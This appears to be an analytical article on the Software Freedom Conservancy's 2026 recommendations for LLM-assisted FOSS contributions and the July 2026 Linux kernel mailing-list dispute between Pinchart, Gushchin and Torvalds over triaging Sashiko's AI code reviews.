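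The SFC is a US nonprofit that gives FOSS projects legal and organizational help and campaigns for people's right to repair the software in devices they own. Its member projects include OpenWrt, a version of Linux for routers. The SFC also sues to enforce copyleft licences. *A Federal Hearing about Rights under GPL* (Kühn, 2022), by its policy fellow Bradley Kühn, discusses its lawsuit against the television maker Vizio, in which an early question was whether the GPL is purely a copyright licence or a contract. The SFC has no authority over the Linux kernel, so its recommendations are only advice to kernel developers.

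### From Copilot to the recommendations

The SFC initially took a harder line on AI coding tools. In February 2022 Kühn, in *If Software is My Copilot, Who Programmed My Software?*, criticized GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, then in limited testing. GitHub had admitted that Copilot encountered the GPL's text more than 700,000 times during training, which Kühn took as confirmation that the training data included copyleft code. GitHub's chief executive had said that such training was legal and that users owned the output. The SFC asked why, in that case, Microsoft hadn't trained Copilot on its own private code, such as Office, and had not received an answer when Kühn published the essay.

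Kühn advised anyone who wanted to avoid infringing copyright not to use Copilot. He didn't think AI coding tools were bad in themselves, and he could imagine a good version in which anyone could reproduce and modify the models, and the models, their training data and their output were all under copyleft licences. That summer the SFC left GitHub and urged its supporters to turn against the platform, as The Next Web reported in *GitHub Copilot works so well because it steals open-source code* (2022).

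By October 2024, people were asking the SFC's member projects whether they could submit LLM-generated code. Gingerich (2024), in *Seeking your thoughts on LLM-generated contributions*, invited OpenWrt's contributors to three sessions to discuss it. Eight days later, the Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024) described an SFC committee's ideal coding assistant. The assistant would consist entirely of FOSS, learn only from public data under FOSS licences, help users meet the licence terms of its output, and never help anyone write proprietary software. No existing system came close to this ideal. The committee was still fairly optimistic and thought AI assistants could help newcomers find their way around unfamiliar code.

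In November 2025 the Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) assigned half its staff and a group of volunteers to a new committee called "The LLM Elephant in the FOSS Room". The SFC's *Facing LLM-gen-AI in FOSS* (2026) says everyone involved had concluded that outright bans were no longer a good strategy by themselves. Early in 2026 Denver Gingerich, the SFC's director of compliance, published his own views, writing in one blog post that AI tools made people less inclined to work with existing FOSS communities and that "we should be ok with that". Josh Triplett quoted the passage and objected to it on social media, in a thread that grew to 177 posts.

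The committee held more public discussions before drafting the recommendations. Two of the volunteers, John Sullivan and Stefano Zacchiroli, put their names on them, and many others stayed anonymous.

### What the SFC recommends

The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* lists the most important items first. At the top, the SFC asks the FOSS community to "support, not just tolerate, those who outright reject LLM-gen-AI systems". "LLM-gen-AI" is the SFC's term for tools such as Claude Code and Copilot CLI.

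The second item begins, "Every FOSS contributor deserves self-determination regarding LLM-gen-AI." The SFC was particularly concerned about programmers whose employers order them to use LLMs, often under threat of dismissal. It calls such orders "unconscionable" and wants companies to make LLMs optional and not discriminate against employees who opt out.

The SFC asks projects not to shun contributors who use LLMs. It also supports project leaders who refuse all AI-assisted contributions, and says everyone should respect their decisions. A project with a ban can therefore reject an AI-assisted patch, but should treat its author like any newcomer who has sent an inadequate first patch. The project should thank them and gently explain, even if only in a form letter, why it won't take the patch.

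**Review and understanding.** The SFC says contributors should spend substantial time reviewing LLM output and understand it in depth before they submit it. The kernel's January guidelines are much the same on this point. The SFC also says contributors should send "unattended" contributions, which no person has checked, only to a place the project has set aside for them. Otherwise, they should assume that nobody wants these contributions, because maintainers have little time and should spend it on people.

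The SFC also warns contributors not to overuse LLMs or let their skills decline. The FOSS developers it consulted agreed that LLMs help most when a very experienced developer directs them. If they are right, Jonathan Corbet's worry in May that LLMs were taking beginners' jobs is more serious, because developers gain experience through those jobs.

The SFC calls full disclosure "a moral imperative" because project leaders can't make good rules about LLMs without knowing how much people use them. It wants the commit log to name the tool and its version and briefly describe how it helped, in machine-readable form. In June, the kernel's Assisted-by line had the name and version but not the description. Christian Brauner's July proposal to shorten the line would leave very little of what the SFC wanted. The SFC also asks contributors to archive their prompts and notes as if these were part of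 the source code.

The SFC says that when someone points an LLM at a copyleft project and asks for a patch, the patch must be under that project's licence. It bases this on copyright and on the licence's terms as a contract, an issue raised in the Vizio case. The courts have not settled whether training an LLM on copyleft code creates any obligations, and the SFC expects them to take years. Until then, it considers copyleft the safest licence for generated code, and it warns against assuming that LLMs are "copyright-washing-machines that ruin copyleft".

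**Free and proprietary systems.** The SFC accepts using a proprietary LLM as "an appropriate strategic compromise" when it can massively speed up improvements to FOSS. As precedent, it cites FOSS developers' nearly fifty years of using proprietary tools to write free software. It asks people with the right skills to treat building freer LLMs as a high priority. It also asks users not to turn to an LLM for every problem, and to interrupt one that is clearly wasting computing time. It defers to other experts on the environmental effects of LLMs.

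The SFC describes these recommendations as best practices and says they are not "mandates, demands, conclusions, nor definitions". Linuxiac's headline, *Software Freedom Conservancy Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Code*, was therefore misleading, though the article was accurate.

### How far they apply to AI review

The SFC says in a footnote that it wrote the recommendations for systems that generate text to assist contributors, and doesn't necessarily mean them to apply to other uses of LLMs. It probably wasn't thinking about AI reviewers, since all four of its examples are coding assistants and its practical advice is about preparing contributions. Still, one could argue that a Sashiko review is text that assists a contributor.

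The first two recommendations don't settle whether a patch author has to respond to Sashiko's reviews. The SFC says that nobody should have to use an LLM under duress, but it's unclear whether reading an email from one counts as using it. A developer who refuses to read the email could ask for support under the first recommendation, but the SFC doesn't say what that support should be. Support could mean that a maintainer screens the reviews, or just that nobody holds up the developer's patches for ignoring them.

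The rule on unattended contributions might be a better basis for triage, because a Sashiko email is also LLM output that no person has checked. But a subsystem that signs up for the emails has arguably set aside a place for them. And the SFC's reason for the rule is to save maintainers' time, which is a reason not to make them screen the emails.

### Reactions in June

Lars Wirzenius, a free-software developer who rejects LLMs, went through all 14 items on his blog the day after the SFC published them. They were better than he had expected from his peers' first reactions, but they still disappointed him. He agreed with the first item. He thought the second treated a systemic problem as a matter of personal choice, and he compared LLMs to smoking, which also affects people who don't smoke. He had rarely seen anyone shunned for using an LLM, though he had seen projects block people who carried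 on after being told to stop.

Wirzenius considered the advice on review and disclosure reasonable but unrealistic, because it depends on everyone behaving well. He pointed out that contributors have little incentive to disclose LLM use if doing so makes rejection more likely. Kernel developers had the same problem with the Assisted-by line. His main objection was that the SFC judged LLMs only by their effect on software freedom. He thought this had led the SFC to accept LLMs as inevitable and, in effect, to recommend proprietary systems.

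Many of the replies to the SFC's announcements on the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media sites, were much angrier. Under the SFC's main post, one critic wrote that refusing all AI-generated contributions was the minimum acceptable position. Another argued that LLMs shift control over software production from developers to the companies that own the models, and so threaten FOSS more than any previous corporate attack. The request not to shun LLM users was the most contentious. In a second thread under an SFC post, several people said they would keep shunning them, and one insisted that projects have an absolute right to exclude people whose behaviour they consider unethical.

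Kühn answered many of the critics. He said that free-software activists had once been cruel to people who used Apple and Microsoft products, and that more people would use Linux today if the activists had been kinder. He thought LLM users also deserved sympathy and help. He told another critic that projects were free to turn such contributors away as long as they did it nicely. The drafting committee had argued for days about how to say concisely that an automatic rejection was fine.

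Some critics rejected the comparison with Apple and Microsoft. One said that people who use existing proprietary systems affect only themselves. Kühn replied that proprietary software also affects others, for example when it saves documents in a format that is hard to edit without it. Another critic wrote that a MacBook mostly harms its owner, while LLMs harm everybody. The critics had a point about FOSS projects. A contributor's choice of laptop doesn't affect a patch, but LLM-generated code ends up in the project, where other people have to review it and may inherit a licensing problem. That is a good reason to refuse the patch, which the SFC allows, but a weaker reason to shun the person who sent it.

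Another commenter saw a contradiction in calling LLMs an acceptable compromise while the legal questions were still open. The SFC's advice to use copyleft licences reduces the legal risk but doesn't remove it, since a court could still find that some generated code infringes copyright. Kühn told a different critic that he had a year of notes on the legal questions and that the subject was too complicated for a single statement.

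The recommendations also had defenders. One commenter thought the SFC "mostly gets a lot of things right", and *Best practices for LLMs and open-source contributions* (2026), a blog post, praised the warning about declining skills. The angry replies are a poor guide to what FOSS developers generally thought, because people who broadly agree with a moderate document have little reason to reply. On 26 June the SFC held an hour-long video call to answer questions and collect suggestions for later versions.

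### Was "anti-LLM" a fair description?

In the July argument, Roman Gushchin called the recommendations "anti-LLM in general", according to HotHardware's *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds To Anti-AI Devs*. Tom's Hardware reported that Gushchin considered Pinchart's position quite anti-LLM. These are separate claims, because Pinchart could rely on part of the SFC's advice without agreeing with the rest.

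Gushchin's description of the SFC has some support. The SFC put people who reject LLMs at the top of its list and asked the community to support them, but it asked only that projects not shun LLM users. It backed projects that ban AI contributions. It wrote "We detest using proprietary tools" and said that FOSS developers should resist proprietary systems, including the most popular LLMs. The SFC's announcement, *LLM Backed Generative AI Recommendations* (2026), offered its advice as a way to "minimize the damage caused by using proprietary systems". Kühn went further on the Fediverse, asking for kindness towards people who had "used a terrible tool for a terrible thing". An engineer who builds LLM tools at Google could easily take all this as hostility.

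But nine of the 14 recommendations are advice on how to use LLMs well, which suggests that the SFC doesn't expect developers to avoid them entirely. The SFC says developers "should feel comfortable" choosing an LLM, even a proprietary one, where the benefit to FOSS is large enough. It also wants more people to build LLMs, provided they are freer than the current ones. Kühn told a critic that neither he nor the SFC had taken a general position on AI. People who wanted LLMs out of FOSS were furious with the SFC for not agreeing.

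The recommendations as a whole are therefore not "anti-LLM in general." "Anti-proprietary" would be closer, because many of the SFC's complaints wouldn't apply to an LLM that met its 2024 ideal. A few would remain, such as its objections to compulsory use and to unchecked output.

Gushchin could even have used the SFC's advice to defend Sashiko, an open program that relied on a closed model. The SFC doesn't define "massively accelerate", but Sashiko found about half of a sample of bugs that human reviewers had missed, so using it is arguably the kind of compromise the SFC had in mind.

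## The July 2026 exchange on the media mailing list

Laurent Pinchart cited the SFC's recommendations on linux-media, the media subsystem's mailing list, less than four weeks after they came out. The Russian news site LINUX.ORG.RU reported that people there were discussing a plan to connect Sashiko with Patchwork, the tool that tracks the list's patches.

Connecting Sashiko to Patchwork could have changed what media developers had to do. A maintainer moves a patch forward by changing its status in Patchwork, and the subsystem's rules already required authors to fix or explain every problem that a bot reported. With the two systems connected, authors might have had to treat Sashiko's comments like a failed build. Authors who dislike LLMs can stay away from Sashiko's website, but they can't avoid Patchwork because every media patch goes through it.

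### Pinchart's request and Gushchin's reply

Pinchart wrote that he expected maintainers who wanted to act on Sashiko's reviews to "triage and verify them first before bothering authors", apparently confirming something he had already suggested. He wanted maintainers, not authors, to sort the real bugs from the false positives.

He was asking for less than many later readers assumed. Maintainers could still run Sashiko on every patch, and those who ignored its output would have no extra work. Two weeks earlier, Michael Walle had proposed much the same thing for the flash memory list, for purely practical reasons.

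Pinchart also cited the SFC's recommendations. Ars Technica's report, which Slashdot excerpted, highlighted the first two, on supporting people who reject LLMs and on every contributor's self-determination. Pinchart now argued for triage both because false reports waste authors' time and because authors shouldn't have to deal with an LLM against their will. Anyone could accept the first argument whatever they thought of AI, and it didn't need the SFC's support. Citing the SFC made it easier to treat the whole request as opposition to AI.

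Roman Gushchin did treat it that way. He replied that triage would make Sashiko's goal of helping maintainers "unachievable". If the real aim was to avoid LLMs in general, he wanted to discuss that directly rather than make each use of them more complicated. He added that the SFC's text seemed to express "a very anti-LLM position in general".

His practical argument has some support from the flash memory list, where the maintainers tried something close to what Pinchart wanted. In August, a maintainer complained there that checking Sashiko's comments and copying the important ones into emails took him more time. He asked for Sashiko to reply to everyone, including the author, as a regular reviewer would.

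The same maintainer's experience also shows why authors might want a filter. He found most of Sashiko's comments correct but "not always worth another version" of the patch. Sashiko displayed old bugs as prominently as new ones, and he had no way to tell it that a finding was imaginary. Sending every comment to authors would save him time, but they would have to decide which correct comments they could safely ignore, and a newcomer may not dare to ignore any.

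"Unachievable" was probably too strong. A maintainer who triages still gets help finding bugs, and could check only the most serious findings, as Lorenzo Stoakes had proposed in March. Triage would reduce the time Sashiko saves, and some maintainers might spend more time on triage than Sashiko saves them. How often that happens depends on Sashiko's error rate, which nobody had measured well.

### Torvalds's first message

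Linus Torvalds answered Gushchin at 20:06 Pacific time on 14 July 2026. That was 03:06 UTC on 15 July, so some reports use the later date.

Torvalds first replied "Yes" to Gushchin's remark that the SFC's position seemed very anti-LLM. That reading is doubtful, since the SFC accepts even proprietary LLMs where they help free software enough. He then answered Gushchin's question about whether Linux was against LLMs by writing that this was not the Linux kernel's position. He didn't address Pinchart's question of who should check Sashiko's comments, or mention Sashiko, triage or code review in his own text.

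Torvalds then wrote that he realized some people really disliked AI, but that he would put his foot down on this matter "as the top-level maintainer". At the summit in December he had told colleagues not to make hard rules about disclosing AI use, but now he was ruling out an anti-AI position for the whole project.

In the best-known lines of the exchange, Torvalds then wrote that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects" and that anyone who had issues with that could "do the open-source thing and fork it" or "just walk away". He addressed this to people who wanted Linux to be an anti-AI project. Pinchart's request for triage didn't require that, though Pinchart was about to take a broader position.

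In the passage that Willison excerpted, Torvalds went on to say that AI was a tool, and clearly a useful one. He conceded that this might not have been clear "even just a year ago", and he left open what the economy of AI would eventually look like. But he considered its usefulness settled, and said that anybody who doubted it clearly hadn't used AI.

The concession about the previous year is plausible, since Sashiko's detection rate on known bugs had risen sharply early in 2026 and Torvalds had begun praising AI review only the previous winter. The remark about doubters is weaker. Krzysztof Kozlowski had seen Sashiko's reviews and considered most of the findings false, but he agreed that it found real bugs. Calling AI "useful" doesn't address the main disagreement among people who had used these tools, which was whether the real findings were worth the work of checking the rest.

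The economic question also matters more for Sashiko than Torvalds's brief mention suggests. In July, the public service still depended on Google's money, so it could disappear if Google stopped paying, even if it was very useful.

Torvalds acknowledged that AI could be "a somewhat painful tool", both because of the workload for maintainers and because "it keeps finding embarrassing bugs". He mocked people who put their heads in the sand and sing "La La La" to avoid hearing about it. His solution was to "make sure those LLM tools help maintainers instead of just causing them pain".

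This sentence is the closest Torvalds came to discussing triage, and both sides could use it. Gushchin could argue that a tool causes maintainers pain if they have to check its every comment. Pinchart could answer that a flood of unverified comments is also painful, and that many maintainers also write patches for other people's subsystems. But Torvalds wrote only about helping maintainers, not patch authors, so the sentence fits Gushchin's position better.

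LINUX.ORG.RU made the sentence more specific in its summary, writing that Torvalds wanted AI systems set up to help maintainers and not clog the mailing lists with useless messages. Torvalds made no promise to keep the lists clean, though one would have partly answered Pinchart.

Torvalds then wrote, "We're not forcing anybody to use it," but said he would "very loudly ignore" people who argued against others using it. In the Russian summary, he would ignore people who try to forbid others to use AI. His own wording is broader because it covers people who merely argue, and this matters here because Pinchart had no power to forbid anything on the media list.

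Torvalds then wrote that AI wasn't perfect, but that anybody who pointed to its problems should look in the mirror, "because it's not like natural intelligence is always all that great either". He had made the same point in 2023 about LLMs that write code.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, so errors alone are not a good reason to reject AI review. But that doesn't show that people should pass on an AI's comments unchecked. Kernel maintainers check one another's work before it reaches Torvalds because developers expect human contributors to make mistakes. If an LLM is as fallible as a person, that is a reason to check its work too, and the remaining question is who should do it.

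He ended by writing that the kernel "has been and will continue to be about the technology." He said the social side of open source was important and often very motivating, but a side benefit, and that Linux was not a "social warrior" project and never would be. He said kernel developers worked in the open because it produced better technology, not for "religious reasons", and made decisions "primarily based on technical merit", not out of fear of new tools.

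Pinchart had complained about false positives and appealed to ethics, but he hadn't expressed fear of new tools. His complaint about false positives was an argument from technical merit, so Torvalds's own standard allowed a debate about triage.

### How the press reported it

Much of the press coverage presented the exchange as a dispute over AI that writes code. Ars Technica's *Linus Torvalds to critics of AI coding in Linux* (2026) opened with "anti-AI absolutists" who don't want LLM-generated code anywhere near their projects. Further down, Ars Technica correctly described Sashiko as a review system and mentioned its false positives, but also wrote that Torvalds rejected people who demand that projects accept no LLM-generated code. Slashdot introduced its excerpt by saying the kernel would not ban AI-assisted coding tools.

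Pinchart's request did not concern such a ban. The coverage was right about one implication, because a project that isn't "anti-AI" presumably won't ban AI-written patches either. But readers who saw only the headlines would have thought Torvalds was opening the kernel to AI code. Maintainers had been merging LLM-assisted patches since 2025, and the documentation had included rules for them since January.

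Other headlines left out the subject. TechSpot's *Linus Torvalds tells AI critics to fork Linux or walk away* is accurate but incomplete, and TechSpot described the thread as a discussion of "anti-LLM feelings" and filed the article under "vibe coding", among other keywords. PC Gamer's *It's not like natural intelligence is always all that great either* identified Sashiko as a code review system, but jokingly told readers to fork their favourite "distro". Torvalds was talking about forking the kernel. A distro, or distribution, is a complete operating system built around the kernel, and people fork distros fairly often.

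Tom's Hardware mentioned code review in its headline and described Torvalds as embracing AI as "just a tool" and clearly a useful one. His exact words were "AI is a tool, just like other tools we use", which compares AI with the compilers and checkers that kernel developers depend on every day. The comparison is still open to Stoakes's January objection that LLMs are not just another tool.

*Linus Torvalds odkazuje*, a short item by johny on the Czech site Root.cz, correctly traced the dispute to a proposal to bring Sashiko into the kernel's process.

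### Pinchart's answer and Torvalds's second message

Pinchart answered that there was "no ethical justification" for using generative AI in free and open-source development, according to *Linus Torvalds defends AI code review in the Linux kernel*, a summary of a video about the thread. He didn't return to the narrower issue.

This went well beyond the SFC's recommendations. It also sounds stronger than what Pinchart wrote in May, when he left the ethical decision to each maintainer, though someone can think a choice is wrong and still leave it to others. But his answer shifted the thread to whether anyone should use generative AI at all, which Torvalds had already refused to reconsider.

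Torvalds replied that the discussion ended there. He repeated that Linux had never been a social warrior project and added, "If you don't have technical reasons, you don't have reasons." He wrote that Pinchart could choose not to use AI, but that this was a "PERSONAL choice" with "absolutely no impact on anybody else". A Slashdot commenter quoted these passages.

Torvalds also compared refusing AI to a diet, arguing that people may refuse to eat meat for ethical reasons but that this gives them no say over what others eat. Some readers described the diet as veganism, while the video summary says vegetarianism, but the argument is the same.

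The vegetarian analogy works for a developer who won't use an LLM to write patches, but less well for one who receives an LLM's reviews. A vegetarian at a shared table doesn't have to eat the meat or explain in writing why each piece is unsuitable. On a list where authors must answer every comment, a contributor who rejects LLMs still has to deal with an LLM's comments. Pinchart's original request was close to asking the people who wanted LLM reviews to keep them to themselves.

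Supporters of Torvalds could reply that a bug in a patch isn't a private matter, because it may harm everyone who runs the kernel. That is a good reply when Sashiko is right, but its false reports only give the patch's author extra work.

Torvalds then contrasted Linux with the Free Software Foundation, which treats users' freedom to study and change their software as an ethical cause. He wrote that this difference was why Linux was not GNU/Linux and why his side talked about open source. The foundation calls the operating system GNU/Linux to credit its own GNU programs, and prefers "free software" to "open source". "So keep your ethics where they belong - in your personal life," Torvalds told Pinchart, and he told him not to try to enforce them on others.

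Torvalds took a stricter position in his second message, where he gave non-technical reasons no weight. In the first, he had said that kernel developers decide "primarily" on technical merit, which leaves some room for other considerations.

Taken literally, the stricter rule doesn't describe how the kernel works. Contributions must carry a compatible licence, and only a human can sign off on a patch, both for legal reasons. As another Slashdot commenter pointed out, kernel developers have also accepted changes that replace words such as "blacklist" for non-technical reasons. Torvalds probably meant only that one person's ethical objection shouldn't bind everyone else. That position is easier to defend, but he would still have to explain why this objection is personal when the project has adopted other social standards for everyone.

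### Ts'o, Rostedt and Tesio

According to a Slashdot commenter's summary, Ted Ts'o pointed out in the thread that LLMs have several uses and that lumping them together doesn't help. His criticism applies to nearly everyone involved. Gushchin had answered a request about how reviews were handled with a question about LLMs in general, Torvalds had answered that general question, and Pinchart had then condemned generative AI in free software as a whole.

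Concerns about the copyright of generated code mostly don't apply to Sashiko, because a review comment doesn't put any code into the kernel unless the patch's author copies a suggested fix. But objections to how companies trained an LLM, or to the electricity it uses, apply about equally whether the LLM writes patches or reviews them.

Ts'o had been making a similar case since May, when he wanted to judge Sashiko, like older automated tools, by whether its reports were useful. That standard agrees with Torvalds's emphasis on technical merit, but it also allows for limits on a tool's use, because a tool that is useful on one mailing list could be a nuisance on another.

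Steven Rostedt joined the discussion on 15 July with a message about AI as a tool for reviewing code. At least one outside reader learned from it that the thread was about Sashiko, not code generation.

Giacomo Tesio attacked Torvalds's motives in a reply on 16 July. He wrote that members of the Linux Foundation, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, had trillions of dollars at stake in an AI bubble and needed the technology to look legitimate. He said people who weren't in favour of AI would be "countered or silenced" in every influential technical forum. He also said that Torvalds "faithfully serves the interests of his employers", and that no ethical or technical argument therefore counted if it could annoy them.

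The conflict of interest is real, because the Linux Foundation employs Torvalds and owns Sashiko, and Google, a member of the foundation, developed the program and paid to run it. That is a good reason to want independent evidence of how well Sashiko works, especially since the published estimate of its false positives comes from its developers.

But Tesio offered no evidence that sponsors had influenced Torvalds's opinion. A simpler explanation is that, by December, Torvalds had seen an AI patch review that impressed him. He had also spent years mocking the AI industry's marketing, and in the July message he left the economics of AI open, which someone speaking for sponsors would have had little reason to do. Even if Tesio were right about the motives, they would have no bearing on whether a particular Sashiko comment was correct or who should check it.

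### What Torvalds decided

Torvalds decided that Linux would not adopt a position against AI, and that he would not listen to people who wanted to stop other developers from using it. An ethical objection alone would not change his mind. Since only he merges changes into the mainline, a subsystem that tried to impose a ban on everyone else would have failed.

Torvalds didn't change any written rule. The kernel's guidelines on tool-generated content still allowed a maintainer to refuse an AI-assisted patch or put it at the back of the queue. Nothing in the July messages ruled out doing this because such patches took too long to review, which is a technical reason. A maintainer who did it purely on principle could have cited the guidelines, but would have gone against the plain meaning of Torvalds's second message. Nobody raised such a case in the thread, so it is unclear whether the guidelines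 or the message would have taken precedence.

He also didn't make AI review compulsory. Tom's Hardware noted that Sashiko's emails remained optional for each mailing list. He didn't say whether to connect Sashiko with Patchwork, whether authors had to answer its comments, or whether a maintainer should check those comments first.

In his reply to Gushchin, Torvalds sided with him on whether Linux was an anti-AI project. Some readers took the message as a rejection of triage too, but that doesn't follow, because a developer who was enthusiastic about LLMs could still have wanted triage. Walle, for example, proposed triage for the flash memory list without objecting to AI. The maintainers there were still adjusting their own arrangement in August, and they discussed it as a matter of time and usefulness.

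The ext4 developers had handled the problem differently. They decided to copy Sashiko's reviews to their whole list only after a trial had satisfied them that the false positive rate was low enough, as Ts'o explained in a message that Pinchart quoted in May. Evaluating the tool for a while takes maintainers much less work than permanently checking each report before it goes out. But authors still received unchecked comments during the trial, and the result holds only for ext4 and for the model that Sashiko was using at the time.

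A similar trial might have suited the media list. The maintainers could have checked every comment for a month or two, counted how many were wrong, and then decided whether authors needed protection from them. That would have given Torvalds the technical reasons he asked for, whatever the result.

### Whether anyone is forced to use AI

Torvalds's assurance that nobody has to use AI is true in the narrow sense that no kernel rule requires developers to write code with an LLM or to run one before posting a patch. Developers can contribute to Linux without an account with an AI company.

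The assurance less clearly covers an author who receives an AI review without asking for one, because the author doesn't choose the settings. Gushchin wrote in May that all of Sashiko's email policies had come from maintainers and that he didn't push his own preferences. This protects maintainers, but not authors, from having Sashiko imposed on them.

Requirements for authors vary by mailing list. The table compares four arrangements from 2026, two of which are uncertain or may have lapsed by July.

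| Mailing list | Who gets Sashiko's comments first | What the author has to do |
|---|---|---|
| KVM | The author and the list | Generally nothing, unless a maintainer asks for a fix |
| Flash memory, before the change proposed in August | The maintainers | Deal with whatever a maintainer passes on |
| Memory management, under Andrew Morton's March rule | Anyone who reads Sashiko's website | Resolve or refute every question |
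| Media, if the rule on bots covers Sashiko | Not settled in the thread | Fix or explain every reported problem |

On the KVM list, the assurance holds up fairly well. An author may find the emails annoying but can delete them, and if there is a real flaw, a person will ask about it. On the flash memory list, authors didn't have to read unfiltered LLM output. But under Morton's rule, or a strict reading of the media rule, an author who refuses to engage with the LLM can't get a patch merged. That author is arguably being made to use AI, even though somebody else ran the program.

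One reply is that patch authors have always had to satisfy tools they didn't choose. Nobody can ignore a compiler warning on principle, and developers have tolerated reports from closed-source checkers for years. A maintainer is also entitled to ask questions about a patch, whatever their source.

This reply works best when a maintainer has read the report. If none has, the author has to spend time on a question that nobody has yet decided deserves an answer. Authors who object to LLMs on ethical grounds then also have to work with one directly instead of answering a colleague.

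"Nobody is forced" is therefore true only in parts of the kernel where authors may ignore the raw reviews or a maintainer reads them first. Torvalds could have kept his promise to contributors by endorsing either arrangement, without making Linux an anti-AI project. The KVM arrangement would also have met Gushchin's objection, since it doesn't require maintainers to check every comment. But an author who is free to ignore Sashiko may ignore a real bug, and if no maintainer reads the reports either, the bug goes into the kernel.

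## Support and criticism after the July post

Phoronix, a news site that covers Linux development, was among the first outlets to report Torvalds's message. It described him as lashing back at "some kernel developers that are against AI/LLM usage". By 16 July the story had reached general technology and gaming sites, which often picked it up from one another. For example, PC Gamer credited The Register, and Windows Central credited GamingOnLinux.

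Many people probably saw the message as a short quotation. Willison posted an excerpt on 16 July, and Daring Fireball's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) carried the same passage the next day without comment. The excerpt opened with Torvalds putting his foot down and ended with his view that AI is useful. It left out his later remarks that AI can be a painful tool and that nobody has to use it. Someone who read only the excerpt would not have learned that the argument was about code review.

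Some longer articles had the same gap. Virtualization Review's *Linux Creator Plants Foot on AI Open Source Contribution Issue* (2026) explained the kernel's rules on AI-assisted patches accurately but didn't mention Sashiko. Torres (2026) wrote in *Linus Torvalds* that Torvalds didn't want to police whether contributors wrote code with Copilot or ChatGPT. He may well think so, but his message mentioned neither product, and the kernel's guidelines do ask contributors to disclose such use. The Decoder's *Linus Torvalds tells AI critics in the Linux kernel community to fork* correctly called Sashiko a review system but left out Laurent Pinchart and the request for triage.

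Several outlets took Torvalds's side. HotHardware used the headline "Go Fork Yourself" and blamed a "relatively small but very noisy contingent" of politically active programmers, without giving evidence of its size. Windows Central's *Linux is not a "social warrior project," says its creator Linus Torvalds* printed the full message and called him pragmatic. It added that he was "not actually advocating for AI", which is true in the sense that he didn't urge anyone to use it. It's FOSS wrote that he had "settled the question for good".

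Cafe Bedouin, in *The Tag They Had to Invent*, complained that the press had read the post as "a pragmatist closing a culture war", and argued that Sasha Levin's December 2025 patch on coding assistants was the decisive document. The correction is fair for AI-written code, since Levin's rules did more than the July post to settle how people submit it. But Levin's rules don't cover AI review, so neither document contains an answer to Pinchart.

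Some coverage dealt with the dispute itself. The 19 July episode of the podcast LINUX Unplugged, *Fork Around and Find Out* (2026), listed agentic review, Sashiko and Patchwork among its topics. On 1 August, LINUX.ORG.RU described both Pinchart's request and Roman Gushchin's objection to it.

### Who took a side

The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) seems not to have publicly answered Torvalds, who had agreed with Gushchin that its recommendations were very anti-LLM. The SFC had already partly answered this criticism in its June announcement by addressing its "urgent recommendations" to people who use AI coding assistants because their employers order them to.

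The Free Software Foundation, which Torvalds had contrasted with Linux in his second message, seems not to have replied either. It was working on its own AI policies that spring. Kernel developers who took a public position, such as Ted Ts'o and Steven Rostedt, mostly did so in the mailing-list thread.

Most of the visible reaction therefore came from people outside the kernel, in forum threads. These threads are useful for finding arguments but not for measuring what developers think. Anyone can vote in them, including people who have never sent a patch, and a vote doesn't show which part of a comment the voter liked. In one large thread, the top comment, with 178 upvotes, called Torvalds's view broadly reasonable but then listed six problems with AI, including extra work for maintainers, environmental damage and the loss of skills. Both supporters and critics of Torvalds could have voted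 for it. Christian Cleberg, a blogger who responded to Willison's excerpt, found the backlash predictable and the real debate "far more nuanced".

### The case for Torvalds's position

Supporters often argued that if kernel developers refuse to use LLMs, attackers may find security bugs first, since attackers have no ethical objection to these tools and can use them to search the kernel's public source code. This is very plausible, and Torvalds had made much the same argument in May, when he said that bugs found with AI were hardly secret.

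The argument supports searching existing code more directly than it supports Sashiko. An attacker needs a bug in a kernel that people are running, and Sashiko mostly reviews patches that nobody has installed yet. Catching a bug at that stage still prevents a later attack. But waiting two days for a maintainer to check the report before the patch's author sees it hardly affects security, as long as the patch isn't merged in the meantime.

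One critic answered that LLMs were only limiting the damage from writing the kernel in C, and that developers should move to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Another commenter replied that Rust doesn't stop logic errors or misunderstandings between subsystems, and that nobody is going to rewrite millions of lines of C. The reply seems right, because Rust will help with new drivers, but LLMs can search the old code now.

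The difficulty of enforcing a ban, which Kees Cook and Mark Brown had raised in 2025, also supported Torvalds's position. LLM-written code is hard to recognize, and it is even harder to tell whether a person found a bug with an LLM's help before fixing it by hand. As Ts'o's remark about Debian 8 had shown, a ban would also need a careful definition of "AI".

None of this weakens the case for triage. The enforcement argument is about AI-written code, which people can hide. But Sashiko's emails come from a known address under settings that maintainers choose, so a subsystem could easily stop them or send them only to maintainers.

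Other supporters focused on results. One Slashdot commenter wrote "Results over tools" and added that contributors should answer for what they submit whether or not they used AI. Tom's Hardware wrote that AI tools generally only need to be good enough for a particular use, and cited Sashiko's discovery of bugs in code that people had already reviewed.

This is clearly correct for a single bug report. A real memory leak needs fixing no matter who or what found it. It is less clear which results to count when judging a whole review system. A maintainer might count the bugs it catches, while a patch author might count the hours spent on false reports. A critic such as Drew DeVault would also count harm to people who have nothing to do with the kernel.

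sicpers.info's *Free Software and LLM Contribution Policies* defended LLM use on historical grounds. The first GNU programs ran on proprietary versions of Unix, because no complete free system existed, and people wrote them with proprietary compilers, libraries and editors. Developers can still work on free programs under Windows or macOS. On this account, an anti-LLM rule muddles the message of software freedom, because a project starts to judge people by their view of LLMs. It can also split a community, and in the worst case a replacement project takes over. This happened in the 1990s to GCC, the GNU project's compiler, when developers who were unhappy with its management created a version called EGCS.

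The history is accurate, but GNU's developers used proprietary Unix to build its replacement. Someone who cites this precedent to defend Gemini should probably also want a free model to replace it eventually. Mauro Carvalho Chehab had asked for something like that in May, and the SFC had recommended it in June.

### Supporters who feared more careless code

Some people agreed with Torvalds but expected his post to have a bad effect. In one forum discussion, a programmer who approved of careful AI assistance worried that "vibe coders" would take the post as permission from the most famous programmer in open source. Another participant doubted it would change much, because such people already felt justified. Lorenzo Stoakes had feared the same kind of publicity in January. The headlines about "AI coding" made his fear more reasonable, since a beginner could easily have read them as an invitation.

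The guidelines gave maintainers some protection by letting them reject a patch that its author couldn't explain. But someone still has to open the patch and question the author to find that out. AI makes patches easy to produce, while maintainers have no more time than before. Before the July post, Neowin had compared the effect to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker overwhelms a server with requests.

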